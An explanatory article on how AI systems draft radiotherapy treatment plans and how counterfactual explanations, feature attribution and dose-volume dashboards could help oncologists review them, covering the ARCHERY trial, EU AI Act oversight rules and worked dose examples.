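# Counterfactual explanations and interactive dose-volume dashboards for overseeing AI radiotherapy plans

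## How AI treatment plans are made and reviewed

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation, most often X-rays that a machine aims at the tumour from many directions. More than half of all cancer patients receive it at some point, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning* (Chow, 2026). The beams also harm the healthy tissue they cross, so hospital staff work out in advance where each patient's beams will enter, what shape each beam will have and how much radiation it will carry. The resulting treatment plan consists of the machine settings for a course of radiotherapy and the three-dimensional dose a computer calculates from them. The unit of dose is the gray (Gy), which is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue.

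AI systems now draft parts of radiotherapy plans, and sometimes whole plans. A radiation oncologist, the doctor in charge of the treatment, still has to approve, change or reject the draft, and developers offer two kinds of tool to help with that decision. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to a model's inputs that would change its output in a specified way. For example, it might state that the plan would have met its lung limit if the tumour had been a centimetre further from the heart. An interactive dose-volume dashboard shows how much dose each organ receives and lets the clinician change a goal and see how the other figures change. What either tool can add depends on what the reviewer already sees in ordinary planning practice.

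### From the scan to the approved plan

Planning begins with a CT scan of the patient lying in the treatment position. The scan shows the anatomy and also gives the electron density of the tissue, which the computer needs to calculate how the beams will deposit their energy. Where soft tissue is hard to see, staff add MRI or PET images.

The oncologist then draws contours on the scan. One contour encloses the visible tumour. A wider one includes areas where it may have spread, and a further margin allows for movement and small errors in positioning the patient. Together these make up the target, the volume that must receive the prescribed dose. The oncologist also contours the organs at risk, which are healthy organs near the target whose dose the plan must limit, such as the spinal cord, salivary glands, bladder or rectum. Aggarwal, Court and colleagues (2023) estimate in *ARCHERY*, the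 protocol of a large trial of AI planning, that this work takes even an experienced practitioner two to three hours per patient. Two oncologists will not draw the same contours, and Chow notes that the differences can be large enough to affect the dose and the outcome.

The next step is the prescription, which specifies the total dose and number of sessions, for example 60 Gy in 30 sessions. It also lists dose limits for the organs at risk, only some of which are mandatory; the rest are desirable.

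A medical physicist or a dosimetrist (a specialist in planning) then looks for machine settings that meet the prescription. Nobody sets thousands of beam intensities by hand. The planner states the goals and an optimiser searches for settings that come close to them, a procedure known as inverse planning. In simplified form the optimiser minimises

F(x) = w₁f₁(Ax) + w₂f₂(Ax) + … + wₙfₙ(Ax).

Here x is the list of beam intensities and A is a matrix that converts intensities into dose, so Ax is the dose at every point in the body. Each function f is a penalty for missing one goal, such as the average squared shortfall below 60 Gy inside the target, and each w is the weight on that penalty. If the planner raises the weight on the lung, the optimiser returns a plan that gives the lung less dose but does worse on another goal. No measurement determines the right weights, so the planner picks some,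 runs the optimiser, looks at the result and tries again. This can take up to half a day. Chow observes that plan quality depends on the planner's experience and the institution's preferences.

The clinical dose engine, the hospital's validated software for dose calculation, then computes the dose from settings that the machine can carry out. A deliverable plan exists only after this step. The oncologist reviews the plan by looking at the dose on each slice of the scan, the summary curves and the list of limits. A physicist checks the plan's integrity and whether the machine can deliver it. Chow writes that in complex cases the review may ultimately depend on subjective trade-offs.

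Aggarwal and colleagues report that the whole sequence can take up to four weeks in rich countries and up to twelve in poorer ones. In online adaptive radiotherapy, by contrast, staff revise the plan to match the patient's anatomy that day. They have only minutes for contouring, optimisation and checking, which leaves the reviewer less time to find a mistake.

### Reading a dose-volume histogram

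A plan contains a dose for every point in a three-dimensional scan, far too many numbers for anyone to read. The standard summary is the cumulative dose-volume histogram (DVH), a curve showing, for one structure, what fraction of its volume receives at least each dose. In symbols,

V(D) = (volume receiving at least D) ÷ (total volume of the structure).

The dose-volume curve starts at 100%, because every part of the organ receives at least zero dose, and it never rises as the dose increases. The ideal curve for a target stays at 100% up to the prescribed dose and then drops steeply, while the ideal curve for an organ at risk drops steeply from the start.

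The figures below are invented, for a lung tumour with a prescription of 60 Gy.

| Dose of at least | Share of the target | Share of the healthy lung |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Gy | 100% | 100% |
| 5 Gy | 100% | 55% |
| 10 Gy | 100% | 40% |
| 20 Gy | 100% | 25% |
| 30 Gy | 100% | 15% |
| 40 Gy | 100% | 8% |
| 50 Gy | 100% | 4% |
| 60 Gy | 95% | 1% |
| 65 Gy | 5% | 0% |

Clinicians read single points off such curves and give them short names. D95 is the dose that at least 95% of a structure receives. It is 60 Gy for this target, which meets a common form of prescription. V20 is the share of a structure that receives 20 Gy or more, which is 25% for the healthy lung. The mean dose is the area under the curve, about 13.5 Gy for the lung if straight lines join the rows of the table.

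The DVH curve doesn't show where in a structure the dose falls. In the example, 5% of the target receives less than 60 Gy. If the target measures 100 cubic centimetres, that is about a teaspoonful of tissue. The curve is the same whether that tissue lies in the outer margin or in the middle of the tumour, but the difference matters clinically, so oncologists look at the slices as well. The curve also depends on the contour being correct, which matters more when software draws it. If a rectum's outline leaves out the part nearest the prostate, the curve will omit the dose to that part and look excellent.

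A DVH also does not show what the dose will do to the patient. Tumour control probability (TCP) models estimate the chance that a dose controls the tumour, and normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) models estimate the chance that it causes a given side effect. Both probabilities typically follow an S-shaped curve, staying low at low doses, climbing steeply over a middle range and then levelling off. Modellers fit the position and steepness of the curve to the records of earlier patients, so an NTCP of 12% for lung inflammation applies to patients like those in the records, under the treatments of that time.

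Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي وتخطيط علاج السرطان... من ساعات إلى دقائق* describes a lung cancer study published in September 2026, in which automated plans for 33 patients lowered the mean dose to the best-functioning parts of the lung by 15.1% compared with manual planning. Calculations suggested less radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lung, among the patients likely to benefit. The newspaper distinguishes this forecast from proof that fewer patients fell ill, and reviewers should likewise treat a normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) as a forecast.

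### Where AI enters, and what can go wrong

AI was first applied to contouring, which remains its most mature use. Chow reproduces an example in which two oncologists' manual outlines differ visibly but their AI-assisted outlines nearly coincide. AI assistance does make the outlines more consistent, but two people who correct the same draft tend to agree even if the draft is wrong.

The drafts can be badly wrong. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026), a review of AI failures and successes across industries, lists anatomy that contouring models may get wrong because it was missing from their training data, including changes left by surgery, a compressed abdomen, and a spacer (material that a doctor places between the prostate and rectum to separate them). Occasionally the software draws an organ in the wrong part of the body. Such gross errors are easy to spot,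 but smaller ones can still change the dose enough to matter clinically, and the usual accuracy scores, which measure how much two outlines overlap, may miss them. Chow adds that targets are harder to contour than organs, particularly in the head and neck, because the edge of a target is partly a clinical judgement about where the cancer may have spread.

Once the contours exist, AI can enter the planning at three points. The most common method, knowledge-based planning, predicts an achievable dose from past plans. Developers fit a model to an archive of approved plans to learn how dose relates to anatomy, such as how the dose to the bladder varied with how much of it lay close to the target. For a new patient, the model estimates the DVH that a good plan should reach, and the optimiser uses that estimate as its goal. Newer deep-learning versions predict the dose point by point in three dimensions.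 The oncologist may see only the finished plan, or the plan with the prediction beside it as a benchmark.

A predicted dose may not be achievable with any combination of beams, so a second step searches for machine settings that come close to it. The patient would receive the dose those settings produce, so a reviewer needs to know whether the screen shows that dose or the predicted one. The prediction can also strike a poor balance between treating the tumour and sparing healthy organs. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* points out that such models frequently learn one institution's planning preferences rather than the best available strategy. If the training plans come from a hospital that accepted high bladder doses, the model will predict high bladder doses and the final plan will match them. Models can also go out of date as techniques change.

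Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score, can take over the planner's job of adjusting the optimiser's weights. The software changes a weight or a dose goal, runs the ordinary optimiser, receives a score for the resulting plan and tries again. Over many practice cases it learns which setting to change when, for example, the lung is over its dose limit. The oncologist sees a normal plan from the normal system. An undeliverable dose is less of a concern as long as the usual optimiser and dose engine are still used. The main weakness is the score. Somebody had to decide how many points to deduct for a gray to the heart relative to a gray missing from the target, and anything the score leaves out can get worse without penalty. The plan does not show how the score was set or what it left out.

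The third use is to recommend the dose itself, either as a prescription at the start or as a change partway through treatment. The model learns from past outcomes, using scans, dose records, genetic data or clinical history to estimate tumour control and side effects at different doses. The oncologist sees a number, perhaps with a TCP and an NTCP, and has much less to inspect than with a plan, where an odd dose distribution may be visible on a slice. Patients who received high doses in the past also differed from those who did not, often in ways that the records do not capture, so the model can attribute to the dose an effect that was due to those differences. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* finds that many published outcome models are retrospective, lack sufficient external validation and are based on small, inconsistent datasets. A dose that suits the average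 patient may also be impossible to deliver to a particular patient without exceeding the limit for a neighbouring organ.

The same review finds that the simpler methods are widely used in clinics, while the more advanced ones mostly stay inside the large academic centres that built them. *Clinical commissioning and introduction of an in‐house artificial intelligence (AI) platform* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the advanced ones, a planner for head and neck cancer at Duke University. Staff open it from within the commercial planning system they already use, and its AI models run on a separate workstation.

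### The ARCHERY trial

The largest prospective test so far, ARCHERY, evaluated the Radiotherapy Planning Assistant, developed by the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The software outlines the areas at risk of tumour spread and the organs that radiation could damage, then produces a plan with a knowledge-based component inside a commercial planning system. The trial covered cervical, prostate, and head and neck cancers at six public hospitals in India, Jordan, Malaysia and South Africa, countries where a shortage of trained staff keeps many patients from treatment.

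In ARCHERY, local staff made a plan for each patient in the usual way, and the AI software made another from the same CT scan. For head and neck cancer, the clinician first outlined the visible tumour by hand, so the automated process still included a manual step. All patients were treated with the staff's plan, whereas doctors at a Toronto hospital could choose an AI plan to treat prostate patients. ARCHERY collected no treatment outcomes.

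The protocol of Aggarwal and colleagues defines success as "overall treatment plan acceptability". Two experienced oncologists independently score the contours from 1 to 4, and a third settles any disagreement over whether they are acceptable. Software checks the dose against predefined DVH limits. If the plan misses a limit, two reviewers decide whether a feature of the case, such as a very extensive tumour, justifies this. A plan is acceptable only if contours and dose both score 3 or 4. A score of 4 means the contours need no edits, or the dose meets every limit. A score of 3 allows minor contour edits, or a missed desirable limit, where the reviewers expect no major clinical effect. An acceptable plan is therefore one that a good department could use, possibly after some correction.

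The investigators planned for 990 patients, 330 per cancer, because they expected 95% of plans to be acceptable and wanted to show a rate above 90% after allowing for chance. They wrote that clinicians would be unlikely to accept a rate of, for example, 80%.

Ajay Aggarwal, who leads the trial, presented the cervical and prostate results on 18 May 2026 at the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology congress in Stockholm; the session appears in ESTRO's *Highlights* (2026). The fullest public account is a King's College London news release, *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026). It reports that the trial recruited more than 1,000 patients and that the software planned radiotherapy "to a high standard" in more than 95% of cervical cases and 85% of prostate cases. The release describes these results as pre-publication and does not define "a high standard", which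 presumably means that the plan was acceptable under the protocol.

If it holds, the cervical result met the trial's own threshold and the prostate result did not. With about 330 prostate patients, the 85% figure has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so even the upper end is just short of 90%. King's College London describes the prostate figure as suitable for routine use. That may be a fair judgement where the alternative is a three-month wait, but it applies a softer standard than the protocol does. ARCHERY did not have the same panel review the manual plans, so nobody can tell from these figures how many of them would have passed. King's College London expected the head and neck results later in 2026, but none had been found by early October.

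The figures also depend on who was in the trial. The trial excluded patients who had had surgery to remove the tumour. By July 2025 the registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence tool to automate radiotherapy treatment* (2022), also excluded anyone with metal in the treatment field, such as a hip replacement, though it allowed dental implants. Both exclusions remove unusual anatomy, where contouring software performs worst. The percentages are also not directly comparable with those of other studies. In the lung study that Asharq Al-Awsat reported, three doctors who did not know the source of each plan judged 87.9% of the automated plans acceptable with no edits, a stricter test than ARCHERY's.

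The 85% pass rate for prostate plans means that about one in seven fell short. A panel of specialists, each with more than ten years' experience, identified those plans using a written scoring guide. In routine use, staff at the local hospital would have to identify them. According to the ISRCTN entry, staff download the plan, recalculate its dose in their own system and put it through peer review before treatment. ARCHERY kept the local teams blind to the automated plans, so it measured how often the software produces a poor plan but not how often a busy oncologist would notice one.

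### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The person overseeing the system, here the oncologist, must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Under these requirements, a screen with only a plan and an approve button would probably not be enough.

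EU law classes AI in a medical device as high-risk when an outside body must assess the device before sale, as is generally the case for treatment-planning software. The duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices.

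The United States has no general counterpart to Article 14 and addresses human oversight through device regulation. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* reports that most commercial AI products for radiotherapy reached the market through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s 510(k) route, which is based on similarity to a device already on sale, through its De Novo route for new kinds of device, or through similar routes abroad. Most of the cleared products do bounded tasks, such as contouring and planning support, where a person can readily check the output. The 21st Century Cures Act (2016) exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the FDA still regulates most planning tools.

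### What a finished plan leaves out

Suppose the invented lung plan arrives for approval with a D95 of 60 Gy and a lung V20 of 25%, inside the department's limit of 30%. An oncologist can confirm these numbers in a minute. Deciding whether to approve the plan is harder, because that depends on how it compares with plans that are not on the screen. Another arrangement of beams might lower the V20 to 19% but raise the mean heart dose from 8 to 14 Gy. Or reaching 19% might mean lowering the D95 to 57 Gy. If the V20 could be lowered to 19% without making anything else worse, the plan on the screen is a poor one, even though it passes every test.

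A plan is Pareto-optimal if improving it on any one goal would make it worse on another. Checking that a plan meets its dose limits doesn't show whether it is Pareto-optimal. For an abstract on pelvic radiotherapy in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART I* (2026), researchers checked plans against the dose objectives of EMBRACE II, a cervical cancer study, and 85% met all of them. The researchers then used the upper quartile of the doses in those plans as a benchmark for what current equipment can realistically achieve. This gave them tighter objectives, such as keeping the share of the bladder that receives 30 Gy or more below 75%. A plan could therefore meet every official objective and still give the bladder a higher dose than necessary.

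An experienced planner remembers some of the alternatives, such as four failed attempts to spare the heart before settling for the fifth plan, and an oncologist can ask that person what else was possible. With an AI planner, there may be nobody to ask. A dose-prediction model produces one answer directly, while a reinforcement-learning planner works through many intermediate plans but normally outputs only the last. Each alternative used to take up to half a day of skilled work. The automated system in the September 2026 lung study took about eight minutes per plan, so a hospital could now compute neighbouring plans and show their trade-offs to the person who has to sign off on the treatment.

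## Building a counterfactual explanation of a treatment plan

Fast planning software could produce dozens of plans similar to the one awaiting approval, more than any oncologist has time to read. A counterfactual explanation presents one or a few of these, such as the most similar plan that lowers the lung V20 from 25% to 19%. Developers must decide which changes count as small and which inputs may change. They must also confirm that the treatment machine could deliver the resulting plan, because the standard mathematics does not include this check.

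### The formula

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the formulation that later methods build on. Its explanations are meant for people affected by automated decisions, such as a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused her on an income of £30,000 but would have lent to her on £45,000. This tells her which fact the decision depended on and how much it would have had to change, without revealing how the bank's model works.

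Developers train a model by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and adjust the input instead. They look for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, f is the model and y′ is the output the user is asking about. The squared term penalises any difference between the model's output and y′. The term d(x, x′) measures how far the altered input lies from the original. Without it, any input that produced y′ would do, including a different patient's scan. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to this distance. The software starts with a low λ and raises it, solving the problem again each time, until the output is close enough to y′. Because this search can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, Wachter and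 colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. They suggested offering the others as alternatives.

Their default distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ,

which adds up the change in each feature k after dividing it by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how far a typical record lies from the median. The division puts kilograms, years and grays on one scale. Adding absolute changes rather than squared ones tends to produce answers that alter one or two features and leave the rest alone, which makes them easier to read.

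The choice of distance can change the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then looked for the changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. The results for one strong student, with race held at its actual value, were as follows.

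| Distance measure | Earlier grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the student's real record) | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared changes, unscaled | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The unscaled measure produced an impossible grade average of minus 1.6 because grades range over a few points and exam scores over dozens, so even an absurd change in grades counted as small.

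Wachter and colleagues call their default distance a sensible first choice and expect users to refine it for each subject. In radiotherapy, that refinement is a clinical decision. Suppose that, in a hospital's archive, the lung V20 typically deviates from the median by 6 percentage points and the maximum dose to the spinal cord by 3 Gy. The default distance would then count 3 Gy more to the cord as the same size of change as 6 points more of V20. But if a patient's cord already receives 44 Gy against a limit of 45, the extra 3 Gy would exceed the limit, so the two changes should not count as equal. Scaling by the archive can also make large dose increases count as small if past planners paid little attention to an organ, because its doses will vary widely. Like the weights in the optimiser, the distance reflects what the department considers important, so clinicians should set it.

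The formula also assumes that the model returns a single number, but some outcome models return a curve showing the chance of being alive at each point in time. In *Counterfactual explanation of machine learning survival models*, Kovalev and Utkin (2020) handle such models by comparing the average time to the event and searching for the smallest change that lengthens it by a chosen amount. In their example, a patient is told that taking three tablets instead of one would have lengthened the time to the required value.

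### Changing the anatomy, the goals or the dose

For a treatment plan, the x in the formula could stand for the patient's anatomy, the goals that the planner gave the optimiser, or the dose itself. The resulting explanations sound alike but give the oncologist quite different information. The figures in this table are invented.

| What changes | Example | What it explains | What the clinician can do |
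|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy or contours | With 5 cm³ less overlap between bladder and target, the model would have predicted a mean bladder dose of 35 Gy instead of 40 | The planning model | Check the contour and correct it if it is wrong |
| Goals or weights | With 2 Gy more allowed to the heart, the lung V20 would fall from 25% to 22% | The trade-off between goals | Choose the other plan |
| Dose | With a mean dose of 28 Gy to a salivary gland instead of 30, the predicted risk of dry mouth would be lower | The predicted outcome | Ask for a plan with that dose, which may not exist |

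Clinicians can't move a patient's bladder to get a better plan, so an anatomy counterfactual is mainly a way to inspect the model. If a small change to the outline of a distant organ altered the predicted bladder dose, a physicist would have good reason to distrust the prediction. However, Wachter and colleagues point out that although a counterfactual shows that the output depends on the features it changes, it doesn't show that the features it leaves unchanged are irrelevant.

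The oncologist can redraw contours, unlike anatomy. When an explanation shows that the plan would exceed its rectal dose limit if the rectum's outline moved 3 mm forward, the reviewer knows which slice to check again.

Counterfactuals that change a patient's anatomy are hard to make realistic, which *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, names as the main limitation of counterfactual explanations in its field. In the pelvis, an unconstrained search might return a bladder that runs through bone. Anatomy counterfactuals are also hard to test. As *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* observes, an experimenter could in principle alter a real object as the explanation describes and see whether its true class changes, but nobody can produce patients with the altered anatomy.

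Some published counterfactuals change the input far more crudely. *CausalX-Net*, a study of a model that outlines brain tumours, removed the contrast-enhanced MRI scan from the input, and the region that the model had labelled as enhancing tumour disappeared in 25 of 30 cases. The study takes this as a sign that the region is probably active tumour and proposes using it to plan an extra dose there. That is a large step, because enhancing tumour is by definition the part that lights up on the contrast scan, so a competent model should stop labelling it when that scan is missing. The result shows which scan the model relied on, but it is little evidence about where to send more radiation.

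A goal counterfactual is the most useful of these explanations for someone who has to approve a plan. The oncologist can act on it directly, and staff can verify it the same day by rerunning the optimiser with the changed goal. It should describe changes in grays and percentages of volume rather than in optimiser weights, which a clinician could not interpret. Only the ratio between weights affects the result, so doubling the weight on the target has the same effect as halving the weights on every organ, and one plan would have two equally correct explanations. A goal counterfactual explains the trade-off but not necessarily the AI. If a dose-prediction model set the original goals, changing one of them shows what a different goal would have produced, but not why the model set the original one.

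A dose counterfactual describes how a predicted outcome would change with the dose, so it has every weakness of the outcome model. In palliative radiotherapy, for example, *Explainable Deep Learning Model for Predicting Overall Survival* found that its model linked the prescribed regimen to survival, but warned that the link is "not a rationale for dose escalation". Doctors may have given longer courses to patients they expected to live longer. The word "counterfactual" is also used in two senses. Choi, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, in *Missing confounding information in counterfactual prediction models*, use "counterfactual prediction" for estimating the causal effect of a treatment on side effects, which requires data on why each patient received that treatment. Wachter and colleagues' formula uses no causal model and describes only how the software's output would change.

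### From a question to a deliverable plan

The following example uses invented figures. A patient with a throat tumour has a prescription of 60 Gy, and the AI plan reaches a D95 of exactly 60 Gy. The left parotid gland, a salivary gland in front of the ear, receives a mean dose of 30 Gy. A normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) model estimates the risk of lasting dry mouth from the mean dose D to the gland:

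NTCP = 1 ÷ (1 + (D₅₀/D)⁴), with D₅₀ = 40 Gy.

D₅₀ is the dose at which the risk reaches 50%, and the exponent sets how steeply the risk climbs. At 30 Gy the ratio is 1.33, its fourth power is 3.16, and the risk is 1 ÷ 4.16, or 24%.

**Choosing the question.** The oncologist wants to know what it would take to lower the risk to 20%. A sensible target is a risk at which the oncologist would consider a different plan. A counterfactual for 23.9% would be easy to find but pointless, and one for 5% would need a gland dose below 20 Gy, which may be impossible for this patient.

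A counterfactual explanation of a treatment plan should keep the patient's age and anatomy fixed and propose only changes the machine can deliver. It should also respect mandatory limits, such as the maximum dose to the spinal cord. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (Sin and Toutounchian, 2025) shows one way to enforce such constraints, although despite its title it isn't about radiotherapy, and its medical example uses heart-disease records. Its software takes pairs of records that the model classifies differently and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds the point where the classification flips. It discards every flip point that breaks a rule, such as one that would make a patient younger, and returns the remaining point nearest the original record. If none remains, it freezes features such as sex and searches within 20% of the original values of the others. Across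 four datasets, its answers were 5% to 50% closer to the original record than those of existing tools.

**Search.** With one input and a simple formula, algebra is enough. A risk of 20% requires (40/D)⁴ = 4, so D = 40 ÷ √2 = 28.3 Gy. The general formula reaches the same answer gradually. If the gland dose in the archive typically deviates from its median by 4 Gy, a λ of 100 leaves the dose at 30 Gy, because missing the target costs less than moving. A λ of 1,000 gives 28.5 Gy and a risk of 20.5%, and a λ of 10,000 gives 28.3 Gy and 20.1%. (These values of λ apply when the risk is a fraction, 0.20 instead of 20%.)

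The tool could now display a message saying that if the mean dose to the left parotid were 1.7 Gy lower, the risk of dry mouth would be 20% instead of 24%. This describes the NTCP model correctly, but it is incomplete and possibly dangerous as advice on the plan, because the model's only input is the gland's mean dose and nothing in the calculation represents the tumour. The message also doesn't specify where in the gland to reduce the dose.

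To produce a deliverable plan, the planner adds a goal of 28.3 Gy for the gland, runs the optimiser again and has the clinical dose engine recalculate the dose. In this example the target touches the gland, and the new plan lowers the gland dose partly by underdosing that edge of the target. The target's D95 falls from 60 to 57.5 Gy. The oncologist can now see that the four-point reduction in risk comes with this loss of target coverage, and would probably reject the plan.

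One run of the optimiser does not prove that the loss is unavoidable, because another beam arrangement might do better. The display should therefore present 57.5 Gy as the result of the best plan found, not as a physical limit.

The planner can present a few diverse alternatives by repeating the search with different rules about which planning goals must be relaxed. The table applies the same NTCP curve to both glands.

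| Plan | Target D95 | Left gland: mean dose, risk | Right gland: mean dose, risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the screen | 60.0 Gy | 30.0 Gy, 24% | 22.0 Gy, 8% |
| A: nothing else may get worse | 60.0 Gy | 29.4 Gy, 23% | 22.0 Gy, 8% |
| B: target coverage may fall | 57.5 Gy | 28.3 Gy, 20% | 22.0 Gy, 8% |
| C: the right gland may receive more | 60.0 Gy | 28.3 Gy, 20% | 26.0 Gy, 15% |

Plan A misses the 20% the oncologist asked for, but it slightly improves on the original without making any of these measures worse, so the original plan was not Pareto-optimal. Plan C reaches the 20% and keeps the target covered, but it raises the risk to the right gland by seven points while lowering the risk to the left by four. An oncologist who saw only the first sentence, about 1.7 Gy, would not have known any of this.

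Software can look for varied alternatives automatically. Sin and Toutounchian describe DiCE, an open-source package that searches for k alternatives c₁ to cₖ at once by minimising

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₖ).

The loss penalises alternatives that miss the desired output, and the distance penalises those far from the original. The last term, diversity, rewards alternatives for differing from one another. Without it, the three nearest answers might all be versions of plan B with D95 values a tenth of a gray apart. In a planning tool, the diversity term should probably compare alternatives by which organ or target receives a worse dose in exchange for the improvement, since the oncologist has to choose between these trade-offs.

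Computing three alternative plans one after another takes 24 minutes at eight minutes per plan. That is acceptable if they are ready before the review, but too slow for online adaptive radiotherapy unless the tool blends plans computed in advance.

### How feature attribution differs

Most explanation tools in medical AI are not counterfactual. A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the model's actual output. Applied to the NTCP formula above, it would assign the whole risk to the gland's mean dose, which is correct but unhelpful. Attribution is more informative when there are many inputs, and *New insights into automatic treatment planning for cancer radiotherapy* (Abrar, Jia and Chi, 2025) provides a detailed example.

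The reinforcement-learning agent under study plans prostate radiotherapy. At each step it receives the dose-volume histogram (DVH) curves of the target, bladder and rectum and picks one of 18 actions, each of which raises or lowers one optimiser setting by a fixed amount. It stops when a plan scores the maximum of 9 points on ProKnow, a standard scoring system, or when it runs out of steps. The agent had been trained on a single patient.

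To trace the agent's choices back to the curves, they used a method called integrated gradients. It compares the actual input x with a baseline b, here a DVH of all zeros. The attribution for point i on the curves is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x),

where F is the probability that the agent picks a given action. Added up over all inputs, the attributions equal F(x) − F(b), so the method accounts for the whole difference in probability. Drawn on the DVH as colours, they show which stretches of which curve pushed the agent towards, for example, lowering the weight on the rectum.

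Abrar and colleagues compared six versions of the agent, saved between 100,000 and 200,000 training steps. Because the agent picks its actions partly at random, each version planned 39 patients five times, giving 195 plans per version. The average starting score was 5.15 according to the paper's text and 5.75 according to a table, and every version raised it to at least 8.75. The earliest version reached the maximum score on 143 of its 195 plans, taking about 22 planning steps. The version saved at 160,000 training steps reached it on 191 plans, taking about 14. The two later versions reached it on fewer plans, 177 and 185.

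The attributions changed as well. In one case where the rectum exceeded its limit, the rectum's curve contributed almost nothing to the untrained agent's leading action but clearly contributed to a trained agent's. The researchers also checked, organ by organ, whether the attributions matched the excess dose that each action later removed. The versions scored from about 0.25 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement, and those with higher scores needed fewer steps. Agreement with the immediate gain in plan score was weaker, around 0.2 at best. The better versions therefore responded to the parts of the DVH that were over the limit, but only moderately closely, and six snapshots of a single training run are weak evidence for a general rule.

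The heat maps also showed that the agent often lowered the weight on the rectum when the target was receiving too much dose, which a reviewer might not expect. The later versions also did this when the bladder was close to its limit. Lowering one weight makes the other two count for more. When the target and one organ were both over their limits, the last three versions reduced the weight on the other organ, and this helped both the target and the organ that was over its limit in 76% to 80% of instances.

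Such a heat map shows a planner that the high-dose end of the target's curve prompted the agent to relax the constraint on the rectum. It doesn't show how far that curve would have to drop before the agent left the constraint unchanged, or what plan would have followed. It also leaves out the agent's memory of earlier steps, which influences its choices and is stored as two sets of 32 numbers with no clinical labels. Abrar and colleagues fed the agent artificial DVHs and found that the memory settled into distinct patterns depending on which organs were over their limits. This finding is reassuring for a developer but of little use to an oncologist.

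Attribution depends on the choice of baseline, much as a counterfactual depends on the choice of distance measure. When the researchers raised the organs' baseline from zero to 0.01, the heat maps still agreed with the originals by about 88% or more, and a smaller shift left them nearly unchanged. The study used a simple setting with one target, two organs and an in-house planning system. It suggests that the heat maps may increase trust, or let a planner step in when the agent makes an unreasonable choice, but it did not test them with clinicians.

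The same agent could support a goal counterfactual with little extra work. A developer would force it to take a different action at one step, let it finish, and show the two final plans side by side. That comparison would be closer to the oncologist's choice than a coloured curve is. For medical images, *GANterfactual* found that non-experts were more satisfied with counterfactual images than with two kinds of attribution map, which highlighted the regions that influenced the AI but didn't explain why they mattered. Satisfaction is a weak measure, though, because people can be pleased with an explanation that misleads them.

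### Existing tools

Several recent studies contain parts of what a plan counterfactual would need. *Evaluation of an interpretable deep-learning model for the automated plan review* (Fan, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for the physicists who check plans at a cancer hospital in Beijing. The study used 576 plans, 18 of which were anomalous, meaning that they followed the guidelines but had unconventional settings. The model compresses 30 features of a plan into eight numbers, then reconstructs the features from those numbers. Because it was trained on normal plans, it reconstructs unusual ones poorly, so the size of the error serves as an anomaly score. To explain a high score, the software replaces one feature at a time with its average in normal plans and records how far the score falls. The number of beam segments and the amount of radiation per beam had the most influence.

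This is a feature attribution that uses counterfactuals. The software tests what would happen if a feature were ordinary, but it doesn't look for the smallest set of changes that would bring the plan below the warning threshold. That search would be a natural next step, and physicists could use it. Fan and colleagues set the threshold low enough to catch every anomalous plan, so about four in ten warnings concerned normal plans, and someone has to look into each one. However, the 30 features describe the machine's settings, not organ doses, so a counterfactual built on them could explain why a plan looks odd but not show whether it treats the patient well. Developers would still have to re-optimise the plan, because changing the radiation from one beam with the other settings fixed also changes the dose.

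*Rectified flow-based prediction of post-treatment brain MRI from pre-radiotherapy priors* (Huisman, Belkacemi et al., 2026) comes closer to a dose counterfactual. Its model predicts what a brain tumour patient's MRI will look like months after treatment, using the scan from before radiotherapy, the planned dose map and the timing and type of chemotherapy. Each prediction takes 0.3 seconds, fast enough for interactive use. For one patient, the researchers multiplied the dose everywhere by 0.8 or 1.2 and compared the predicted scans at day 224. The model predicted less tissue loss around the fluid-filled spaces of the brain with the lower dose.

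Little evidence supports these images, although they look persuasive. Of the 25 patients in the dataset, 21 were used for training, two for validation and two for the final test. All had received the same standard treatment, so the model had little chance to learn the effect of a different dose. A version without treatment information scored about as well as the full version on similarity to the real scans (0.89 against 0.88, where 1 is identical). Huisman and colleagues draw no conclusion from such a small gap and prefer the full version because only it can simulate changes in both dose and chemotherapy. But if dose information does not improve the prediction, an oncologist has no grounds for believing the model's images of what another dose would have done. Multiplying the whole dose map by 0.8 also cuts the tumour's dose by a fifth, and an image of better-preserved brain tissue doesn't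 show how much tumour control would be lost.

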